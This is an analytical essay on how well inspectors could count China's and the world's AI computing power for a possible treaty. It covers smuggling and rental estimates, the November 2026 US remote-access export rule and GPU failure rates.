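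But public estimates are nowhere near that close, and the agencies may not do much better in the next few years. Epoch AI's survey of estimates for Huawei's 2025 production includes about 805,000 chips from SemiAnalysis, 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's figure is the only government estimate in the group and the furthest from the others, though Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The agencies' private figures could be much better, but there is no public evidence that they are.

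A 5% error is plausible for the chips an American company sold if the US government uses that company's shipping records. It is much less plausible for China's total, which also includes smuggled chips, stored parts and the output of at least ten Chinese designers. Chinese officials estimating American chips might reasonably doubt the best records, because American companies produced them.

Whether a 5% error is acceptable depends on what the agreement requires. Suppose each country must destroy 90% of its chips, and inspectors have missed 5% of one country's stock. That country would keep about 15% of its original computing power instead of 10%, roughly 50% more than the agreement allows. The same percentage error also leaves more computing power uncounted in a larger stock. If the United States has about 14 million H100e, 5% is 700,000, well over a third of the total ChinaTalk counts in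 China.

### Reasons to misstate the baseline

A country might overstate its baseline if the agreement set its future limit as a percentage of what it declared. If every country could keep half, a country with 1.8 million H100e that declared 2.2 million could keep 1.1 million instead of 900,000. Governments also like to look strong, and officials with a computing power target have a reason to report that they met it. China's published figures may be somewhat inflated for that reason, but the uncertainty about units makes it impossible to tell.

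Understating is more useful to a country that wants to keep chips outside the agreement. A country might also be tempted to understate if an honest declaration would embarrass it. If China declared its smuggled chips or its TSMC dies, it would confirm that its companies had evaded export controls, and the details might help the United States close the routes they used. An amnesty for past violations would make an honest declaration easier, but it would be politically difficult in Washington.

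Inspectors would catch an overstatement more easily than an understatement. They could ask to see the 2.2 million H100e, and the country would have to show them or claim that the missing chips had failed. To catch an understatement, inspectors would have to find undeclared chips or parts.

A country can also declare its stock honestly and still gain by enlarging it before the baseline date. Buyers rushed to acquire HBM in a similar way in December 2024, before new controls. News of the controls had leaked that August, giving buyers months to prepare, yet Samsung shipped more than half of its total in the final month. Talks on an AI agreement would probably be public for longer, which would give countries more time to stockpile. Negotiators could set the baseline at a date before the talks began and count anything acquired later against each country's limit, but they would then depend even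 more on old sales records.

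## Imported, smuggled and rented computing power

Inspectors in Chinese factories would see none of the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle in or rent abroad. Governments have good records of licensed imports, poor records of smuggling and hardly any of rentals.

### Licensed imports

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, then began reviewing applications for the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

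The public learned how many chips were involved only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers and BIS approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approvals come to at least 880,000 H100e. That is nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for all earlier legal imports and about equal to Huawei's expected output for 2026.

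Far fewer chips have arrived. The data include 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Mathur notes that these orders were still marked "not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

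Nvidia's revenue from licensed chip sales to China was $2.4 billion in one quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). If those chips were all H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, Nvidia sold about 96,000, or roughly a ninth of the 879,000 approved. An analyst who counted approvals as imports could therefore overstate China's stock by almost 800,000 H100e.

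One reason for the gap may be that China restricts these purchases too. It generally discourages companies from buying American AI chips, though it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Licensed imports therefore depend on decisions in two capitals, and they can change much faster than factory output. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips and Nvidia and AMD had delivered them, China would have gained about as much computing power as Huawei would make in four years at its 2026 rate. (Some of the requests may overlap, since rival sellers can apply to supply the same customer.)

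Licensed imports are the easiest of the three foreign sources to verify, because the seller has shipping records, the US government has the licences, and Chinese customs should have a record of each arrival. If an agreement gave inspectors access to all these records, they could count licensed imports almost exactly.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

No government publishes a figure for smuggled chips, so analysts infer one from known cases. Epoch AI estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

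The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and about 111,000 H100e.

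These are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth of servers did, although it also says that most of the servers were diverted there. Epoch AI therefore discounts the documented amount, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have detected:

**smuggled total = documented diversions × share that reached China ÷ detection rate**

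Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. The median result is about 530,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, this implies that roughly 132,500 of the 282,000 documented H100e reached China. The table keeps the 132,500 fixed and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
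|---|---|
| 10% | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 221,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 |

Epoch AI's full range for this estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone produces most of the uncertainty. The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on research into other crimes, which suggests detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than some other smuggled goods because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable but too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 50%.

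A single detection rate is also an awkward assumption when two cases dominate the total. Investigators could catch most smugglers and still miss most of the chips if they overlooked one operation as large as Supermicro's. Such models are also sensitive to news of a single case. ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case.

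### The resale market

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 for the year. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total to roughly 146,000.

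Journalists can observe China's chip resale market because selling these chips is not illegal there and vendors want customers to find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Sales per vendor are much harder to establish, and the top of Epoch AI's estimated range is about 60 times the bottom. Epoch AI estimates that resale totaled about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

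Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion cases. This produces the final median of 660,000 and a narrower range than either method gives alone. The low end is 290,000, higher than the 180,000 and 230,000 of the separate estimates, because the two draws are seldom both very low.

The narrower range is justified only if the two methods have different errors. They may share some, since both rely on what reporters find. A more cautious range would be about 200,000 to 2 million.

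### Comparing the estimates

The other two public estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives the medians, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
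| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. ChinaTalk counts one Blackwell model, the B200, as about 2.5 H100e. In its total of 452,000 H100e, ChinaTalk also counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as equal to an H100, whereas Epoch AI, in converting the CNAS figure, assumes that about a third were older, slower A100s.

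The overlap is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical vendor sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

US officials have private evidence, but the information they have made public is less precise. Officials believe China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That number would be consistent with every estimate in the table.

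Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a serious problem. Officials told Bloomberg that the Thai company that bought Supermicro's servers plainly lacked the data-centre space to run them, and that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country were not a red flag, and that Huawei's progress meant Chinese buyers didn't need to smuggle Nvidia's hardware. The claim about Huawei is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's cases, in which smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price.

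Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of what is in China. An inspector could therefore estimate the world total to within 3%, which would be very good work, and still miss every smuggled chip in China.

### What is known about Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to estimate the number of smuggled chips from a discrepancy in the records. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are the "missing" chips in Epoch AI's list.

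Some of the uncatalogued chips may not be missing. Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). That is suspicious, but it also means some of the uncatalogued chips could be in buildings Nvidia didn't inspect. Others may have been in transit or storage. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the uncatalogued chips went to China.

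The US Justice and Commerce Departments are conducting a criminal investigation, and Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The firmest physical evidence is a server rack of 72 chips found in Shanghai. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally delivered the rack to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers but did not name the customer. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. This is good evidence that one rack reached China illegally, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed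 sent it or what happened to the 50,000 chips.

The case has a large effect on the total because, at a detection rate of 25%, each diverted chip that investigators document counts as four. It could add from zero to 444,000 H100e to the estimate, depending on how many of the 111,000 H100e are proven to have reached China.

Nvidia says that in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the following eight months, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times. At the average value per chip of Megaspeed's earlier imports, that would be roughly 24,000 chips. A verifier who treated Nvidia's list as proof that sales had stopped would have missed these chips.

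Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

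His testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not show how much. He said the chips leak out through "our customers' customers' customer". If so, Nvidia's sales records identify the first buyer and perhaps the second, but the chips are diverted later.

### What customs records can show

Customs records can help estimate smuggling without relying on detected cases. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers at the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, it would represent around 180,000 H100e. At the doubled prices that some smuggled chips sell for, it would represent around 90,000.

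The direction of the gap makes sense. Smugglers have a strong reason to hide shipments from Malaysian authorities, because since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. They have less reason to hide them from Chinese authorities, because selling the chips in China is legal. Chinese customs data might therefore be the better record of smuggled imports, although that could change if an agreement held China responsible for them.

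But the gap may have causes other than smuggling. The figures cover servers in general, many of which contain no AI chips. Countries also differ in how they record goods that only pass through a free-trade zone, and in whether they list where a shipment came from or where the goods were made. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it can't provide a reliable number of chips.

Large imports into Malaysia are even weaker evidence of smuggling because the country is building many data centres. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia surged in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls (TrendForce, 2025), but both smugglers and ordinary cloud companies had reason to buy there.

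Authorities seize very little of the computing hardware that is smuggled. Malaysian customs linked one syndicate to at least five cases and seized chips worth more than 100 million ringgit, or roughly $25 million, according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. That is about 1% of the value in the Supermicro case.

### Chips that serve China from abroad

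A Chinese developer can use a foreign chip without anyone smuggling it. Suppose TSMC makes a chip for Nvidia in Taiwan, and a data-centre operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys it and rents it to a company in Shenzhen. The production monitor counts one chip in Taiwan, and Malaysian customs records one import. China has no record because only data crosses its border. The chip adds to the computing power that China can use, even though every record is correct.

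Chinese companies commonly rent computing power abroad. They lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Much of the computing power that American companies are building in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years.

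Governments in the region know little about who uses the chips. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half powered only H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, it could run 500,000 H100e. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure could be higher, but some of the capacity runs ordinary servers, so it could also be much lower.

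### Why estimates of renting differ so widely

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two ends measure different things. The upper figure is the computing power that anyone in the world could rent, which King reaches by subtraction:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Leading American designers' AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 | 20 million |
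| Subtract sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Subtract chips used by leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort out Nvidia's remaining, unidentified customers | 9 million |

China could rent all 9 million only if no one else rented any. King's lower figure comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The 9 million is useful mainly as a limit on what undiscovered rentals could add.

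ChinaTalk also started from known projects. It assigned a range to each large cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, added ranges for other American, European and Asian data centres, and then applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Like Epoch AI's detection rate, the multiplier is based on little evidence.

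Cloud providers could narrow the range considerably because they know whom they bill. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would answer. Even their billing records might not identify every Chinese user, because a Chinese developer can rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller.

The amount of computing power a company rents also changes faster than the stock of chips it owns. A company that rents 100,000 H100e for three months uses as much computing time as one that owns 25,000 for a year. An annual average would hide the short rentals that matter most for a limit on training. A developer could rent 18,000 H100e for a weekend and finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty.

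Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large training runs from far away. During training, the chips in a cluster mostly exchange data with one another, so the developer's distance from them matters little. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubts that large training runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this delay would matter more if a developer tried to split one run between clusters in different countries. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested.

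### What the US rule of November 2026 changed

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly restricted where a chip could go and who could buy it. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the customer received no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a new rule that extends the controls to some rentals. The rule took effect four days later.

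The rule requires a licence for advanced American chips in any data centre that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). It applies in the same way to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. For a single chip, TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8, or 15,840, so the threshold equals:

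**12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100e**

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres that share work are counted together, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also covers chips used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Without that provision, a foreign firm could train a model itself and hand over only the finished model.

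The added record-keeping is the most useful change for tracking computing power. Chip suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Licence applications should also give the US government its first systematic data on large rentals.

Those data will have gaps. The rule doesn't cover rentals below the threshold, and 758 H100e running at half their peak 8-bit rate could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The rule is designed to stop large-scale access, so it would be too loose to enforce the draft treaty's limit. It also exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It covers only technology subject to US export controls, so a Chinese company could avoid it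 by putting Huawei chips in a foreign data centre.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not grant that authority. If a court agreed and struck down the rule, the requirement to keep records could end with it.

Its effect on Chinese developers is still uncertain. The restrictions have largely cut off their access to newer and more powerful chips, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. But existing providers still have time to apply for licences, and BIS has not said how many it will grant. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100e is from April 2026 and may already be too high.

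The rule also requires a licence for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This should produce better records of first buyers in the countries where most of the known diversions took place. However, all these records go to the US government. An international inspectorate would need the US to share them, and China would need some reason to trust them.

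### Monitoring every producer in the world

One response to these gaps is to monitor every AI chip factory in the world instead of only those in China. If no factory were secret, every smuggled or rented chip would appear in some factory's count, and inspectors would know the world total, apart from errors in the baseline and in the number of failed chips.

They still wouldn't know how much of it China could use. The table below assumes a world total of 20.9 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's 20 million plus the roughly 900,000 that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. It keeps ChinaTalk's figures for domestic production and legal imports. The low case uses the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and King's lower figure for rentals. The high case uses the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figure for rentals. Each rented chip counts only for the country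 that rents it.

| | Low case (H100e) | High case (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 290,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 | 1,800,000 |
| **Usable by China** | **2,324,000** | **4,764,000** |
| **Usable by everyone else** | **18,576,000** | **16,136,000** |
| **World total** | **20,900,000** | **20,900,000** |

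China has twice as much computing power in the high case as in the low case, but a perfect count of the chips made at every factory in the world would be the same in both. Missing this difference matters a great deal if the agreement sets national limits, or if each side will accept limits only when it knows roughly how much computing power the other has, though it may not matter to negotiators who want only to limit the world's total.

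Inspectors could try to estimate the number of smuggled chips by locating every chip outside China and assuming that the rest were smuggled. To get within 100,000 H100e, they would have to account for the other 20 million to within 0.5%. They would also mistake unrecorded chip failures for smuggling. If 3% of the world's chips had failed without anyone recording it, the estimate would be too high by about 600,000 H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's median for smuggling. This method would not detect rentals, since a rented chip is where the records place it.

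Worldwide monitoring would still help investigators once someone had found a chip in the wrong place. If inspectors had recorded the serial number of every chip as it left the factory, investigators could trace the chip to its first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the rack in Shanghai.

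## How long chips stay in service

Public estimates of a country's computing power rarely subtract losses. ChinaTalk adds up the chips China has acquired without removing the broken ones, and Epoch AI's sales database also keeps counting chips after they fail. Both totals therefore overstate the number of working chips. The size of the error depends on the share of chips that fail each year. The annual failure rates implied by published figures range from under 1% to more than 20%.

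### Four meanings of "lifetime"

Part of that spread comes from using one word for different things. A chip fails physically when it stops working and nobody can repair it. Accountants depreciate a chip by spreading its purchase price over a fixed number of years. Owners replace a chip when a newer model would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. Every chip also falls behind as manufacturers release faster ones. A B200 is rated at about eight times the speed of an A100, which came out in 2020.

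Of these, only physical failure removes computing power from the world. A fully depreciated A100 can do as many operations per second as it could when its owner bought it, and a replaced one may go to a new owner. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes an offer of 9,600 "decommissioned" A100s. Each has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at 40% of that peak, together they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 10 days. A verifier who counted them as retired would miss a cluster large enough to break the draft treaty's limit.

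### Faults in large clusters

The most common estimate of the failure rate, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, with GPU problems causing 58.7% of them. (AI chips made by Nvidia and AMD are graphics processing units, or GPUs.) Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* took the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and the 72 from faulty HBM and scaled them up to a year:

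**(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year**

This rate measures interruptions, not lost chips. The GPUs in a training run work in lockstep, so one fault can stop the whole job even if a reset clears it minutes later. The same defective chip can also interrupt training several times.

More recent data from Meta give a much lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Of the 678 interruptions it classifies, 214 came from the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or temperature hardware. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, the annual rate of these GPU-related interruptions is 3.3% per GPU. Meta achieved part of the improvement by isolating misbehaving GPUs more aggressively, which reduces interruptions without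 necessarily reducing the number of bad chips. The paper also traces 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers, so a count of interruptions can far exceed the number of defective machines.

Many faults need only a restart. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s used to train a language model in 2025. Over 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failures, 10 of them with GPU error codes. The recommended remedy for all 10 was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Those 10 faults would give an annual "failure rate" of 13%, even if every chip returned to service.

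The nearest thing to a count of lost chips comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors among 848 GPUs in 855 days, about 60% of them from a single GPU. At most 10 GPUs, or about 0.5% a year, had the memory faults that probably led operators to replace them. That figure excludes any GPUs that operators replaced for other reasons. Most of these memory faults appeared during early testing, so a fleet that has already passed its tests should lose fewer chips this way.

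The longest record is from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of service. In the cleaned data, which *SSH-Net* (2026) also uses, 3,093 of 19,319 GPUs first failed through an uncorrectable memory error and another 1,127 by losing their connection to the server. Together, these failures affected about 4% of GPUs a year. Both faults can lead operators to replace a GPU, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

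| Fleet | Event | Events per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | GPU fault that interrupted training | 9% |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | GPU fault that interrupted training | 3.3% |
| Lablup's cluster | Fault with a GPU error code | 13% |
| Titan | First serious memory or connection fault | 4% |
| Delta | Memory fault that probably led to replacement | 0.5% or less |

IBM reported that hardware in its AI clusters failed at an even higher rate of 2–5% a month, and that many failures required repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If each failure had permanently removed a chip, IBM would have lost 22–46% of its fleet within a year. More plausibly, most of the failed hardware returned to service.

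It seems reasonable to guess that well-run clusters permanently lose 1–5% of their chips a year, with 9% as a cautious upper figure. But none of these studies tracked modern AI chips late into their service lives, and Titan's failures began to rise in 2016, about four years after it began operating.

### Which faults are permanent

When a row of memory cells in a modern GPU develops an error that the chip can't correct, the chip can substitute a spare row at the next reset. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Delta, found that uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per GPU on H100s as on A100s, but that row substitution and related mechanisms dealt with 92% of those on the H100s. A higher error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more chips are lost.

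Nvidia's *RMA Policy* allows the return of a GPU with faulty memory once attempts to repair the memory fail and Nvidia's diagnostic tool confirms the failure. One such failure is a new uncorrectable error in a section of memory that already has eight substituted rows. Blackwell chips can first switch to a spare memory channel, if they have one. A chip that qualifies for return may still do most of its work correctly, so an owner without a warranty would have good reason to keep using it.

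Warranty payments are only indirect evidence of chip losses. Nvidia paid $894 million in claims in 2025, eleven times as much as in 2024, according to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026). Over the same year, claims rose from 0.17% of quarterly product sales to 0.90%. Warranty Week attributes some of the increase to higher sales and costlier repairs. The totals are in dollars and don't separate repairs from replacements, so they can't be converted into a number of dead chips.

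### The dispute over depreciation

Large cloud companies depreciate their AI chips over five or six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that this was too long, since Nvidia now releases a new design about every year. He claimed the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. If he is right, the companies are overstating their profits, but this doesn't change how many chips still work.

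Cloud companies reply that old chips still earn money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Nvidia's finance chief says A100s sold six years ago are still fully used. ServerNews' *AWS* reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired an A100 server, and that a Google executive says Google's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are fully used.

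ServerNews points out that these companies all have an interest in reassuring investors. "Fully used" also describes only the chips that still work, so it could be true even if a third of the A100s from 2020 had failed. CoreWeave's contract is even weaker evidence about physical life, because the chips it covers may have been built several years after the A100 was designed.

At the other extreme, an unnamed Google architect said in 2024 that a heavily used data-centre GPU lasts only one to three years. An average life of three years would mean losing nearly 30% of chips a year. That rate is hard to reconcile with Meta's data, in which even temporary GPU faults were less than a third as frequent.

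Old data centres give owners another reason to keep old chips. An eight-GPU A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts and suits halls built to supply about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's newer racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an owner can't install them there without rebuilding the hall. Some customers also keep using older chips because they need more precise arithmetic than the newest AI chips offer.

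### What resale prices show

A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*, citing the Financial Times, gives the prices as about 200,000 yuan at the end of 2025 and 600,000 yuan by June 2026. Chinese demand was growing while US and Chinese authorities were restricting the supply of newer chips. The increase reflects a shortage in one market, so it can't be used to estimate how long A100s last.

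Resale and rental prices are high elsewhere too. In September 2026 the data firm Silicon Data found that B200s resold for 158% of their launch price, and that A100s and H100s were worth well above what three- to five-year depreciation would imply, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rental prices 9% to 143% above what a six-year depreciation schedule would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

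These prices are good evidence against writing chips off after three years, because buyers evidently expect years of work from them. However, the prices come only from chips that still work, so they are little help in estimating failure rates.

High prices also keep more chips in service. When an old server is worth $82,000, its owner can justify an expensive repair. An agreement that limited new production would probably raise the price of old chips further, so owners would scrap fewer of them. Negotiators who rely on today's scrapping rates may therefore overestimate how quickly existing stocks would shrink under a production limit.

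### How the loss rate changes an estimate

If a constant share of chips, d, fails for good each year, the share that survives after t years is:

**share surviving = (1 − d)^t**

The table applies this formula to one million chips bought on the same day.

| Annual loss rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 970,000 | 913,000 | 859,000 |
| 9% | 910,000 | 754,000 | 624,000 |
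| 20% | 800,000 | 512,000 | 328,000 |

After five years, assuming an annual loss rate of 9% instead of 3% lowers the estimate by about 235,000 chips, and assuming 20% lowers it by 531,000. An analyst might arrive at 20% by mistaking five-year depreciation, which writes off a fifth of the purchase price each year, for physical loss. The failure data don't support a rate that high. The true rate is also unlikely to be constant. Delta's early memory faults and Titan's later failures suggest that losses are highest when chips are new and when they are old.

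Losses are less important in a fast-growing stock because most of its chips are young. If sales grow by a factor of g each year, and always have, the surviving share of everything ever sold is roughly:

**share surviving = (g − 1) ÷ (g − 1 + d)**

With Epoch AI's growth factor of 2.5, that share is 98% at a 3% loss rate, 94% at 9% and 88% at 20%. Ignoring failures therefore causes a fairly small error in estimates of today's world total. The error would become large if production stopped, since existing chips would age without new ones to replace them.

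The oldest chips contribute little to China's total computing power, so their loss rate has little effect on it. China's legally bought A100s equaled about 62,000 H100e when new, and by late 2026 they were around five years old on average. About 54,000 H100e would remain if 3% were lost each year, and 20,000 if 20% were. The difference is less than 2% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts in China. For the whole stock, however, losing 9% instead of 3% would remove about 108,000 more H100e in a single year.

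### Idle chips and repairs

Chips that sit idle may last longer than busy ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that GPU failures on its Titan supercomputer were strongly correlated with heat and use. GPUs far from the cool air failed more often, as did those the scheduling software kept busier. The main cause of failures from 2016 onward was corrosion of one small component on the circuit board, so the size of the effect may not apply to newer chips.

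The failure rate of idle chips matters to a verifier because a country may keep hidden chips in storage. Suppose it stores 100,000 chips for five years. An inspector who assumed a 9% annual loss would expect 62,000 of them to work at the end. If storage reduced the rate to 1%, the true number would be 95,000. Poor storage could instead raise the rate, since a circuit board can corrode even if it is never switched on.

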